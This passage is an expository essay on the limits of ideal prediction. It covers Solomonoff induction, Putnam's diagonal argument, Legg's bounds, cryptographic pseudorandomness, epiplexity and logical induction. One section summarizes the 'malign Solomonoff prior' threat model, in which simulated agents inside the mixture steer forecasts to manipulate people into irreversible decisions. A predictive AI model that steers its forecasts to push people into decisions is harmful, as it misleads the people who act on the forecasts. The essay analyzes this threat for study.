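Let $\mu$ be the true distribution of the record, and let $K$ be its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The mixture contains $\mu$ with a weight of about $2^{-K}$. The other programs can only add to the total, so for every record $x$

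$$M(x) \;\ge\; 2^{-K}\mu(x).$$

The probabilities that a forecaster gives to successive bits multiply to the probability of the whole record, so the log losses add up to minus the logarithm of that probability. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$\text{total loss of } M \;\le\; \text{total loss of } \mu + K.$$

This is the earlier bound for $N$ rivals with $K$ in place of $\log_2 N$, and it too holds for every record, however long.

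If $K$ is 1,000, the true distribution fits into 125 bytes, about two lines of text. Over a million forecasts, $M$ would then lose on average at most a thousandth of a bit more per forecast than the true distribution would. If the true distribution is deterministic, $M$ can give the actual next bit a probability of one half or less at most 1,000 times, because each such forecast adds at least 1 bit to its total loss. If the true distribution involves chance, even a predictor that uses it makes some errors. According to Leike and Hutter, if that predictor makes $E$ errors on average, $M$ makes $E$ plus a term that grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{E}$.

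The bound does not restrict when the losses occur. A predictor could lose 1,000 bits by giving a probability of 50% to a thousand outcomes that were certain, or by giving the truth a probability of 0.1% in a hundred forecasts, at about 10 bits each. The bound is also useless for short records, unless the predictor has already learned most of what it needs from other records. The United States has held 60 presidential elections, and someone who gave each of two candidates 50% every time would have lost 60 bits in all, far less than the 1,000 bits above the minimum that the bound allows.

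The derivation also assumes that some program can compute the true distribution, but the inequality holds without this assumption. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, quotes the statistician Schervish's remark that nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". The derivation never used the fact that $\mu$ was true, so the inequality holds for any forecaster $\mu$ that a program can implement, whatever nature does. If the world is too strange for $M$ to predict, no program can predict it either. Sterkenburg compares this with Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which was that induction may fail but will succeed if any method does.

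Sterkenburg doubts the common view that the weights $2^{-L}$ mathematically justify Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer simple hypotheses. The proof works for any positive weights that add up to at most 1, with an excess loss of at most $-\log_2 w$ for a hypothesis of weight $w$. $M$ is reliable because every computable hypothesis has some weight. The preference for short programs determines which hypotheses $M$ learns quickly, and whether those are the right ones to learn quickly depends on the world.

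### Why no computer can run it

A computer can approximate $M(x)$ from below by running all programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and adding $2^{-|p|}$ whenever a program $p$ finishes printing $x$. The total never falls, and it converges to $M(x)$. But a program that has printed nothing for a billion steps may be stuck forever or may be about to print $x$, and no general method can tell which. The running total therefore gives a lower bound on $M(x)$ but doesn't show how close that bound is.

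Forecasts are harder to compute than these totals, because a forecast is a ratio of two of them and can move up or down as they rise. Leike and Hutter show that the forecasts are only *limit computable*, which means a program can produce a stream of preliminary answers that eventually settles near the right one, but nobody can know when that has happened. Also, some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 add up to less than 1. Rescaling the probabilities fixes this. Leaving out those programs would be cleaner, but for some choices of $U$ the result is not even limit computable.

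### Which computer?

The length of a program depends on the programming language, which is set by the choice of $U$. A pattern that takes 50 bits on one machine may take 5,000 on another. The standard reply is that any universal machine can simulate any other with a translator of some fixed length $c$, so changing machines raises $K$ by at most $c$. That is a good reply for the infinitely long run.

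But $c$ can be arbitrarily large. Consider a machine on which the one-bit program 0 prints ten thousand 1s and then 0s forever, while every ordinary program works as usual with a 1 added in front. Suppose printing 1s forever ordinarily takes 20 bits, so here it takes 21. After ten thousand 1s, ignoring all other programs, the predictor gives odds of $2^{20}$ to 1, or about a million to one, that the next bit is 0. If the 1s continue, it loses 20 bits in a single step. It lost 1 bit earlier, so its total loss is 21 bits, which equals the bound.

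Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that, in general, if a machine's shortest program is longer than $m$ bits, nothing guarantees fewer than $m$ errors. They would like to rule out such machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Müller tried in 2010 to derive a definition from how easily machines imitate each other, but found that the calculation has no stable answer. Requiring a short translator to and from some reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen.

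A pure predictor recovers from a bad choice of universal machine because it sees the next bit whatever it forecasts, but an agent that chooses its own actions may not recover. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans with a prior like Solomonoff's. They construct a prior on which any departure from a given policy probably leads to zero reward forever. As long as the policy earns a reasonable reward, AIXI never departs from it, and so never learns that departing would have been safe. In a game that rewards each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can make AIXI predict only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. A superpredictor that chose its own experiments would face the same danger.

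A universal prior only replaces the choice of prior with a choice of machine. Solomonoff proposed his method as a "gold standard" that practical systems could approximate, but Sterkenburg objects that every computable predictor approximates it for some choice of machine and some limit on computation. He also reports Neth's argument that two defenses of the method conflict. Defenders respond to the objection that the method is uncomputable by pointing to computable approximations, and to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary by pointing out that predictions from different machines agree in the long run. But two computable approximations need not agree in the long run, so defenders can't use both responses.

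### Could a hypothesis manipulate the forecast?

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that Solomonoff's mixture might give a lot of weight to hypotheses that contain strategic agents. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later post, develops the argument and gives examples.

A short program can describe a large universe, because simple laws can have complicated consequences and $M$ puts no limit on running time. Some of these universes might contain intelligent beings who work out that people elsewhere base decisions on Solomonoff's prior. They could then write a string of bits at some conspicuous place in their own universe. "Run these laws and read the bits at that place" is a program, so it belongs to the mixture. If the beings correctly copy the record of someone else's camera, the program stays in the mixture. Once it has enough weight, they can write whatever bit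 would lead the camera's owners to do what the beings want.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes the kind of use that would tempt them. People put someone in a sealed room to think for a year and ask the predictor now what that person will write at the end. Because people act on the answer, a single false forecast could do the damage long before anyone saw the real text.

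Whether this would happen depends on program lengths. The honest hypothesis has to specify the laws of our universe, the camera's location in it, and how the camera turns light into bits. Specifying the location may take many bits, since nothing in fundamental physics singles out one camera. The beings can pick a place with a short description and concentrate on records that important decisions depend on. But they also have to single out the record to copy from all the others they might target, and beings with different aims would split the weight between them. Critics deny that manipulative programs would hold most of the weight. Nobody has calculated any of these lengths, and a different reference machine could reverse the answer, so both sides have only plausibility arguments.

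The bound on total loss limits the damage. Suppose the manipulative programs outweigh the honest ones by 1,000 to 1 and all make the same false forecast. $M$ then assigns the truth a probability of about 0.1% and loses about 10 bits, and every program that was certain of the false bit is ruled out for good. If the honest hypothesis is 1,000 bits long, this can happen at most about a hundred times. A weather service that makes a million forecasts can tolerate a hundred bad ones, but the beings would choose which hundred, presumably those with the most at stake. A single false forecast is enough to do lasting harm if it leads to a decision that no one can reverse.

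### Every program has a sequence that defeats it

No computer can run $M$. Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, even if it learns more slowly than $M$. The proof takes only a few lines.

For any computable predictor, meaning a program that always halts with a forecast for the next bit, there is a sequence it never learns to predict. Each bit of the sequence is chosen using the predictor's own forecast. If the predictor gives a 1 a probability of more than 0.5, the next bit is a 0, and otherwise it is a 1. The predictor never gives the actual bit a probability above 0.5, so its log loss is at least 1 bit at every step. Yet a program can generate the whole sequence by running the predictor and applying this rule, and another predictor that contained that program would have no loss.

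A simple example is the majority predictor, which predicts whichever bit has been more common so far, or 0 if there is a tie.

| Step | 1s and 0s so far | Prediction | Actual bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 and 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 and 1 | 1 | 0 |

The sequence is 101010..., about the simplest after a constant one, and majority vote gets every bit of it wrong. A programmer could add a rule that detects alternation, but a different sequence would defeat the improved predictor. That sequence is fixed in advance and doesn't react to forecasts. It defeats the predictor only because the program that prints it contains a copy of the predictor.

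The same construction shows that $M$ is uncomputable. If a program could compute $M$, the defeating sequence would also be computable, so its program would have some weight $2^{-K}$ in the mixture. The guarantee implies that $M$ would then give the sequence's first $t$ bits a probability of at least $2^{-K}$ for every $t$. But the sequence is constructed so that $M$ gives those bits a probability of at most $2^{-t}$, which is a contradiction once $t$ exceeds $K$.

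Making random guesses does not help the predictor. Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) points out that a program can simulate a randomizing predictor closely enough to estimate its probability of guessing 1, then print whichever bit the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor will be right about half the time at best, no better than blind guessing.

Legg credits Dawid with the related observation that every statistical forecasting system is miscalibrated on some sequences. Putnam's construction produces such a sequence. The event happens whenever the forecast is 50% or below and fails to happen whenever it is higher, so the stated probability and observed frequency are always at least 50 points apart. Foster and Vohra's procedure stays calibrated whatever the outcomes because it draws each forecast at random, and the outcome can depend on the odds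 of the draw but not on the draw itself. Random draws don't guarantee accuracy, however. Their expected Brier score is never better than that of always announcing their average, and if each outcome is chosen to go against that average, the expected score stays at 0.25 or worse.

### How long must a good predictor be?

The defeating sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor it defeats, because its program consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. Legg used this to derive a minimum length for powerful predictors. He says that a predictor *learns* a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every bit correctly. Suppose a predictor learns every sequence whose Kolmogorov complexity is at most $n$. It does not learn its own defeating sequence, so that sequence must have complexity above $n$. Since the sequence is only slightly more complex than the predictor, the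 predictor's complexity must be at least about $n$.

This limit applies only to learning *all* such sequences. A program that always predicts 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all 0s, however complicated its beginning, and a short program can learn every sequence that repeats a fixed block.

Legg also showed that a predictor of about that length exists. The predictor stores $h$, the number of programs of at most $n$ bits that go on printing forever. To forecast the bit after the first $k$, it runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have printed $k+1$ bits. It discards those that disagree with the record, takes the first remaining program in some fixed order, and predicts the bit that program printed next. Without $h$, the predictor could wait forever for programs that are stuck. Once $k$ is large enough, the $h$ programs it waits for are exactly the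 ones that print forever. Storing $h$ takes about $n + 1 + 2\log_2(n+1)$ bits, so for $n = 1{,}000$ the predictor needs about 1,021 bits plus a constant.

The number $h$ and the predictor both exist, but no general method can compute $h$, so someone would have to be told its value.

Legg's last result is that we cannot identify the most powerful predictors by mathematical proof. Suppose a consistent formal system can express the statement that a given program learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. A search program could go through all proofs in order until it found a proof of such a statement, then print the predictor. The search program needs a fixed number of bits plus about $\log_2 n$ to specify $n$. If the search succeeded, this short program would be a description of the predictor, so for large $n$ the predictor's complexity would be far below $n$, which is impossible. Beyond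 some threshold, therefore, the system cannot prove any true statement of this kind. Legg puts the threshold at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of formal system and machine. He infers that work on very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental.

### Putnam's learning machine

Putnam aimed his proof at Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Putnam argued that if Carnap succeeded, one could build a "cleverest possible" learning machine, which would always make the best prediction from the observed facts. He found this absurd because it would mean that "Science could in principle be done by a moron (or an electronic computer)." The idea of such a machine is a forerunner of superprediction.

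Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, reads the proof as showing that a machine cannot both be computable and eventually detect every computable pattern. Putnam believed that scientists escape this conflict by proposing theories and using the first one that fits the data. Sterkenburg replies that this method finds the right theory only if somebody proposes it. If a mechanical rule proposes the theories, the method is itself a program, so it too has a defeating sequence.

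Solomonoff's mixture $M$ meets the first requirement but only a relaxed version of the second. Sterkenburg asks whether the relaxed version is good enough. If "possible predictor" meant anything a program could approach from below, the class might contain a universal member, just as the class of all programs contains one that can run all the others. A program can approach $M$'s probabilities from below, but predictions are ratios of these probabilities, and a program can't approach the ratios in the same way.

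To prove this, Sterkenburg supposes that a program could approach the forecasts from below, and uses it to build another counterexample. The construction prints 1s until the program shows that the forecast for another 1 has passed 0.5, then prints a 0 and repeats. If a predictor learns all computable patterns, its forecast for another 1 must eventually pass 0.5 again after every 0, so the construction never gets stuck printing 1s. The result is a computable sequence in which a 0 keeps appearing when the forecast favors a 1, which contradicts the assumption that the predictor learns every computable pattern. Allowing more powerful kinds of computation reproduces the problem at a higher level.

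Anyone who used an approximation to $M$ would have to decide when to stop computing and announce a forecast. If a program makes that decision, the whole procedure is computable and Putnam's proof applies to it. If no program could make it, it is hard to see how anyone could carry out the method. Giving up probabilities doesn't help either. Vovk and Pavlovic (2016), in *Universal probability-free prediction*, construct a universal system that only lists which outcomes remain possible. They too have to accept rules whose failure a program will detect eventually, and they remark that requiring a stricter form of computability rules out universal systems in all but trivial cases.

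Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal learning machine and that every real learning method relies on assumptions that suit some circumstances and not others. People usually draw the same lesson from the "no free lunch" theorems in machine learning. I see no gap in the proof, but it rules out only a program that learns *every* computable sequence, and superprediction doesn't require that.

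### Does the world contain the defeating sequences?

DragonGod's definition, read charitably, covers only domains that occur in the real world. There is no reason to expect the weather or the bond market to produce the exact sequence that defeats a given predictor. Somebody could build a device that does this by running a copy of the predictor and doing the opposite. If the predictor needs little computation, so does the device. For example, majority vote would fail on a light that blinks on and off. But a sequence that defeats one predictor is usually easy for another, so such examples are a reason to improve the predictor rather than give up.

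No short predictor can learn the sequences behind Legg's minimum length, and Legg proves that these sequences are also extremely slow to compute. Suppose that some program prints a sequence and, from some point on, always takes fewer than $2^n$ steps to reach the $n$th bit. One short, fixed predictor learns every such sequence. After seeing $n$ bits, it runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps each, finds the first one whose output matches those bits, and predicts the bit that program prints next. The same argument works with $2^{2^n}$ in place of $2^n$, so any program that prints a sequence no short predictor can learn must exceed any such limit infinitely often. At the 300th bit, $2^n$ is about $10^{90}$ steps, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If physical processes generate their outcomes in anything like a reasonable number of steps, none of them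 produces a sequence of this kind.

The need for a long predictor is also no great obstacle. A neural network with 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 trillion bits, so Legg's theorem would not rule out its learning every sequence of complexity up to a million or even a billion. The theorem doesn't guarantee that it will, since a file of 1.6 trillion random bits is just as long but can't predict anything.

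One can even define a computable predictor with a strong guarantee. It mixes, with equal weights, all programs of at most 1,000 bits that produce each forecast within a million steps. There are fewer than $2^{1001}$ of these programs, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of the best one by at most 1,001 bits on any record. Putnam's proof still applies, so some sequence defeats the mixture, but that sequence doesn't break the guarantee. The obvious program for predicting it has to run the mixture, which takes far more than a million steps per forecast, so that program is too slow to be included in the mixture. However, no physical computer could run $2^{1001}$ programs, even for one step each.

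## What does limited computing power put out of reach?

Problems far smaller than running $2^{1001}$ programs can be too big for a real computer. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a post by a pseudonymous computer scientist, contrasts the "maximum inference" from some data, meaning everything that follows from it, with the much smaller amount anyone could work out in practice. For example, a map determines the shortest route through a couple of hundred cities, but trying every route would take longer than the lifespan of the universe.

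The example is weaker than it seems because there are better methods than trying every route. Specialized programs have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of cities. A convincing example would be a problem on which every feasible method fails in almost every case, not only in the worst cases. Cryptographers believe they have such problems.

### Bits that nobody can predict

A *pseudorandom generator* is a program that stretches a short random string, called the seed or key, into a much longer string that no efficient test can tell apart from coin tosses. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. A test $D$ reads a string and answers 1 or 0. If $G(s)$ is the generator's output from a random seed $s$ of $k$ bits, and $u$ is a string of real coin tosses, then

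$$\big|\Pr[D(G(s)) = 1] - \Pr[D(u) = 1]\big|$$

must shrink faster than $1/k^c$ for every constant $c$ as the seed gets longer. This is much like the test for outcome indistinguishability, with coin tosses in place of nature's outcomes.

In 1982 Andrew Yao proved that a generator passes every efficient test for randomness exactly when no efficient program can predict its next bit noticeably better than by guessing. One half of the proof is easy, because a program that guessed some bit correctly 60% of the time would distinguish the generator's output from coin tosses, which it would guess correctly only 50% of the time.

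For the other half, suppose a test outputs 1 on 60% of the generator's million-bit strings but on only 50% of random ones. If the bits of a random string are replaced with the generator's bits one at a time, from the left, the test's chance of outputting 1 rises by ten percentage points over the million replacements. At least one replacement must therefore raise it by a ten-millionth or more. To predict that bit from the generator's earlier ones, a predictor can guess it at random, fill in the rest of the string with coin tosses, and run the test. If it keeps the guess when the test outputs 1 and reverses it otherwise, it is correct with a probability of at least 0.5000001. A secure generator with a long enough seed rules out even this small an advantage.

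Nobody has proved that pseudorandom generators exist. They exist if and only if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Proving that one-way functions exist would also settle whether P equals NP, the most famous open question in computer science. The evidence that they exist is that the best ciphers have withstood decades of attacks. The rest of this argument, like most of modern cryptography, relies on the conjecture that they do.

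### A key of 128 bits

Suppose someone publishes a generator's program, keeps its 128-bit seed secret, and prints the output one bit at a time. There are $2^{128}$ possible seeds, or about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. Each printed bit eliminates about half of the remaining wrong seeds. After 168 bits, the chance that any wrong seed still fits is about one in a trillion, so those bits almost certainly determine every later bit.

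A predictor with unlimited computing power would start with equal weights on all $2^{128}$ seeds, lose at most 128 bits in total, and then predict perfectly. A computer that tried $10^{18}$ seeds a second would need about $10^{13}$ years to try them all, which is several hundred times the age of the universe. A computer a thousand times faster would still need ten billion years, and each extra bit in the seed doubles the time. If no method is much better than trying seeds, a feasible predictor can only assign 50% to each bit. Over a million bits it loses a million bits, while the unlimited predictor loses at most 128.

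Encryption creates problems like this in the real world. An army that intercepts a long encrypted order may have enough information to know whether the enemy will attack at dawn, because only one key turns the message into sensible text. But the army may lack the computing power to find that key. A superpredictor, whose computing power has no limit, would have to read the order and be able to break nearly every cipher in common use.

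### Entropy for a limited observer

Shannon's entropy does not capture the difficulty of the generator's output. The seed is the only random ingredient, so a million bits of output have an entropy of just 128 bits. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measures that take the observer's computing power into account. For data $X$ and a time limit $T$, they look for the program that gives the shortest total description:

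$$P^* = \arg\min_{P \text{ runs in time } T} \Big\{\, |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}.$$

Here $|P|$ is the program's length in bits, and the other term is its expected log loss on the data. The best program's expected log loss is the *time-bounded entropy* $H_T(X)$, which measures how much of the data still looks random to the observer. That program's length is the *epiplexity* $S_T(X)$, short for epistemic complexity, which measures how much structure the observer has to learn to predict the rest of the data.

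Suppose we toss a coin a million times, and it has a 70% chance of landing heads each time. A program that gives heads a 50% chance is very short, but its loss is a million bits. Changing the prediction to 70% makes the program perhaps a few dozen bits longer and cuts the loss to about 881,000 bits, so the total of program length and loss is much lower. The data have a lot of entropy and almost no epiplexity. A string that repeats 01 has very little of either.

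Finzi and colleagues prove that, to an observer limited to polynomial time, a secure generator's output looks like coin tosses on both measures. The time-bounded entropy of $n$ bits of output is nearly $n$, and their epiplexity barely exceeds a constant. Such an observer can learn almost nothing from the output, no matter how much of it they study.

In 2020, Xu and colleagues proposed a related measure, which Finzi and colleagues summarize. It starts from a family of models, such as all those that run within some time limit, and takes the lowest expected log loss that any of them achieves. The *usable information* in a piece of evidence is the amount by which seeing it lowers that loss. If the chance of an attack at dawn is 50%, an army that can't break the cipher has an expected loss of 1 bit with or without the encrypted order, so the order contains no usable information. Decrypting the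 order creates 1 bit of usable information. This is impossible in Shannon's theory, where processing a message can never add information about anything.

Xu and colleagues limit the time needed to run a model but not the time needed to find it. For any fixed key, the family includes a short, fast program with that key written into it. This program has no loss, but nobody knows which program it is. The theorem about generators avoids this problem by averaging over all seeds, so no single program can contain the right seed in advance. A limit on computation must cover the search for a good program as well as its use if it is to describe real predictors.

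### Reading structure off a training curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate both quantities with neural networks. Their time limit covers both training the network and using it. Training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ tokens (small units of data) takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, and applying it to a test set takes $2N$ more per token. They vary the network's size and training length within that limit to find the shortest total description.

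The simpler way to estimate the length of a trained network's description uses its training curve. This method takes the network's log loss on each new piece of data, just before training on it, and subtracts the finished network's loss on the same piece. The sum of these differences is the area between the curve and its final level. If the loss falls in a straight line from 4 bits per token to 3 over a billion tokens, the estimate is about half a billion bits. Random data leave the curve flat, and very simple data make it drop at once, so the area is small in both cases.

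This estimate is not rigorous. It subtracts one upper bound from another, which doesn't give an upper bound, and it doesn't show that a program of the estimated length would run in the time allowed. A stricter method trains a "student" network on samples from a "teacher" network and adds up the divergence between their predictions, which gives an explicit description with a known running time. The stricter method is typically 2 to 10 times slower than the simple estimate, which usually gives a value several times larger but ranks datasets similarly. With a budget of $6 \times 10^{18}$ operations, the stricter method measured more structure in English web text than in chess games or small pictures. More than 99% of the information in the pictures was random to networks with that budget.

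### Simple rules, hard predictions

Finzi and colleagues tested these ideas on elementary cellular automata. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, which all update at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors, so a rule is a table with eight entries, and there are 256 possible rules. The networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. The starting row completely determines the answer, so its Shannon entropy is zero under every rule. The measured quantities, for a test set of 100 million tokens, were very different:

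| Rule | What it produces | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic patterns | Low | Low | Falls quickly, then levels off |
| 30 | Apparent randomness | Maximal | Almost none | Does not improve |
| 54 | Interacting patterns | Medium | High | Keeps falling with more computing |

A program that applies rule 30 directly needs only $64 \times 48 = 3{,}072$ table lookups, although Finzi and colleagues call the rule's outputs intractable to predict with limited computation. The networks failed because they had to produce the last row without writing out the rows in between. The experiment shows that a particular kind of learner found no structure, which is a much weaker claim than the conjecture that no efficient program of any kind should succeed against the ciphers.

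In another experiment, networks predicted rule 54 after 64 steps, either directly or by writing out every fourth row along the way. The direct approach worked better with little computing power, and its epiplexity at first rose as the budget grew. These networks had probably learned to recognize moving patterns called gliders and predict what happens when they collide. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave a shorter total description, and epiplexity fell sharply, probably because they had learned the rule itself. The best predictor may therefore be a long list of shortcuts until the budget is large enough to use a short, simple one.

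Hiding part of the starting row can rapidly increase the computing needed for the best possible forecast. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 on 32 cells for 4 steps and hid between 0 and 5 of the starting cells from the networks. Each hidden cell has two possible values, so $h$ hidden cells leave $h$ bits of unavoidable loss. The networks reached that minimum, but the computing needed grew exponentially with $h$, as it would if they tried all $2^h$ possibilities. At that rate, 128 hidden cells would be as infeasible to handle as the 128-bit key.

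The Lorenz system, three equations from a simplified model of convection in air, mixes order and randomness differently. It is chaotic, so tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially (how far this limits forecasts of the physical world is a separate question). Finzi and colleagues trained a language model to predict the system's later state to 10 bits of precision, after enough time for small differences to grow by a factor of $e$ thirty times. Each time they do, $\log_2 e \approx 1.44$ bits of information about the state are lost, for a total of about 43 bits.

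The model's loss was almost the same whether or not it saw the starting point, so that evidence barely helped it predict. It still learned roughly how often the system visits each region, a distribution shaped like a butterfly, but not when those visits happen. More computing power would help only if the recorded digits were the exact starting point, because a sufficiently precise simulation could then follow the path. If they were a rounded measurement, no amount of computing could recover the missing digits.

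### Probabilities for mathematical facts

A predictor with limited computing power also has to be uncertain about mathematics. Let $\phi$ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. Someone with no time to calculate the digit should give $\phi$ a probability of about 10%. But Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, point out that the laws of probability rule this out. If $\phi$ is true, then $1+1=2$ implies it, and a statement can't be more probable than something it implies. A perfect Bayesian would therefore have to be as sure of $\phi$ as of $1+1=2$ if $\phi$ is true, and give it a probability of 0 if it is false.

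Garrabrant and colleagues replace these laws with a weaker requirement, which they describe in terms of a stock market. Every mathematical sentence has a share that is worth \$1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise. The share's price on day $n$ is the probability the system gives the sentence that day. A slow process publishes more theorems every day, and traders try to profit from prices that don't yet reflect them.

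A trader is a program that chooses a trading strategy each day. The time it takes to choose can grow no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far. The strategy states how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices, and these amounts must change smoothly as prices change. Without this requirement, the market might have no stable price for a sentence such as "my price today is below 50 cents". The sentence is true at 40 cents, so everyone should buy, and false at 60 cents, so everyone should sell. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling, no price would be stable. A trader that switches gradually must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the market can settle there.

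A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are limited but its possible gains are unlimited. Suppose the price of $1+1=2$ stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most \$5 and gains another 50 cents every day from then on. A market is a *logical inductor* if no trader of the permitted kind can exploit it.

Some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only when a proof appeared would predict only which sentences are provable. Garrabrant and colleagues instead value a trader's shares under every combination of truth values that the published theorems still allow. Suppose a trader buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents each and ten of another at 30 cents each. If a theorem then shows that at least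 one of the two sentences is true, the shares, which cost \$5, are worth at least \$10, even if nobody ever proves either sentence.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can run such a market. Each day the program adds more traders to a combined trading firm, caps each trader's losses with a budget, and gives later traders smaller shares of the firm. It then searches for prices at which the whole firm can make almost no profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The method resembles Solomonoff's mixture, with traders in place of programs, but a computer can carry out every step.

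### Guaranteed eventually

The guarantees hold because a trader could profit if any of them failed. If the price of a sentence kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy low and sell high forever, so every price must converge. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with 1 for every theorem and 0 for every contradiction.

A logical inductor can also learn patterns long before it can check them. For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, even though no proof covers all inputs at once. It is easy to write down the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input $n$, but checking it may take far longer than $n$ days. If the market kept underpricing these statements, a trader could buy them and profit as they were proved. So for all large enough $n$, the market must give the $n$th statement a probability close to 1 by day $n$. Similarly, if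 no trader can find a pattern in very distant digits of π, the probability that a digit is a 7 approaches 10% long before the market can compute the digit.

None of this guarantees anything about a given deadline. "From some day on" could mean after ten days or after $10^{100}$. The market would still meet the criterion if its first million days of prices were nonsense, because a trader can make only a finite profit in a million days.

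No cleverer design can provide a general timetable. If a program could calculate, for every sentence and every level below 100%, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above that level if the sentence is provable, one could decide whether any sentence is provable. One would search for a proof and, at the same time, for a price below some level after that level's deadline. A logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence converges to a limit below 100%, so one of the two searches would always succeed. No program can decide provability in general, so no such timetable is computable.

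Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical. It uses its resources inefficiently and has no way of choosing which questions to work on. It shows that sensible probabilities for logical facts are possible with a finite amount of computing per day, but not how to get good ones by a given deadline.

### Two domains, one memory

The definition of superprediction therefore needs a third bound, on computation, in addition to those on information and entropy. A feasible superpredictor would be as accurate in every domain as its information, memory and time allow. But all domains would share the same memory and time, so using more for one would leave less for the others.

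Too little memory can by itself put an answer out of reach. Suppose each example contains a thousand random bits and a label for whether the number of 1s in a secret set of positions is odd or even. A learner can find the secret set by storing about a thousand examples, or a million bits, and solving the resulting equations. According to Finzi and colleagues, Raz proved in 2018 that learners need exponentially many examples if their memory grows more slowly than the square of the number of positions. The secret set takes up only a thousand bits, so a system may have enough memory to store the answer but not enough to learn it from a practical number of examples.

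Two domains can conflict when memory is limited. Suppose a town has eight bus routes and eight shops, and a separate fair coin flip decided whether each one operates on Sundays. An agent can study all sixteen answers but keep only 8 bits of memory, and then it gives a probability for each answer. If it stores the bus answers, its loss is zero on buses and 1 bit per question on shops. If it stores the shop answers, the losses are reversed. If it stores half of each, its average loss is half a bit per question in both domains.

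No agent can have zero loss in both. The sixteen answers contain 16 bits of information and the memory holds at most 8, so the total expected log loss over all the questions is at least 8 bits. If $a$ is the average loss per question on buses and $b$ on shops, then

$$8a + 8b \ge 16 - 8, \qquad\text{so}\qquad a + b \ge 1.$$

Some agents with this memory budget can predict perfectly, with a loss of 0, in one domain or the other, but none can do so in both, so a superpredictor with this budget is impossible. Putting two specialists behind a single interface doesn't help, because together they need 16 bits.

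There is no conflict if one agent within the budget can do everything that each specialist does. With 16 bits of memory, the agent can store all the answers. With only 8 bits, it still succeeds if the domains share enough structure, for example if each shop opens on Sundays exactly when its own bus route runs. The agent could also consult an outside record, but that record would then count as part of the memory budget. Time causes a similar conflict only if the forecasts have to share it. An agent that answers one question after another can spend the full time on each, but if both forecasts are due at noon, it has to divide its time between them.

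A larger memory budget doesn't always remove the conflict, because it can also improve the specialists that the generalist has to match. In the town, a bus specialist gains nothing beyond 8 bits, so a generalist with more memory can use the rest for the shops. But if extra memory always improves the forecasts in each domain, a specialist that uses the entire budget will always beat a generalist that has to divide it between unrelated domains. The conflict would be smaller if the compact hypothesis were true, since the generalist would need to store a single efficient algorithm only once. It would still have to store facts particular to each domain, such as which buses run on Sundays.

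The loss from sharing may be small. A formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022, with the values that Finzi and colleagues use, puts the loss from a model's limited size at

$$\left(\frac{N}{4.91 \times 10^{7}}\right)^{-0.339}$$

in natural units, where $N$ is the number of parameters. For 70 billion parameters this comes to about 0.12 bits per token, on top of roughly 2.4 bits that the formula treats as unavoidable. Suppose another domain followed the same formula and shared nothing with language. Giving each of them half the parameters would raise the loss from limited size to only 0.16 bits. A strict definition would still disqualify the generalist, but one that allowed a margin of 0.05 bits in each domain would not. With a thousand such domains, however, each would have only 70 million parameters and a loss from limited size of about 1.3 bits. How close one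 system can come to all the specialists at once therefore depends on how much the domains have in common.

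## Can a predictor forecast events that react to its forecasts?

Depositors, voters and investors read forecasts and act on them, so a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Nearly every result so far assumes that forecasts don't affect outcomes. When they do, a question can have no correct forecast or several, and the forecast with the best expected score is usually false.

### A machine that does the opposite

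Suppose a forecaster types into a box the probability that its green light will flash next. If the number is below 0.5, the green light flashes. Otherwise, a red light flashes. Philosophers call this a *counterpredictive device*, and Ismael (2019) points out in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* that one is easy to build, even in a fully deterministic world.

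No announcement gets a Brier score better than 0.25. If the forecaster announces a probability $p$ of green below 0.5, the box flashes green and the score is $(1-p)^2$, which is more than 0.25. If $p$ is 0.5 or more, the box flashes red and the score is $p^2$, which is at least 0.25. The box involves no chance, so an onlooker who hears the announcement knows which light will flash and scores a perfect 0.

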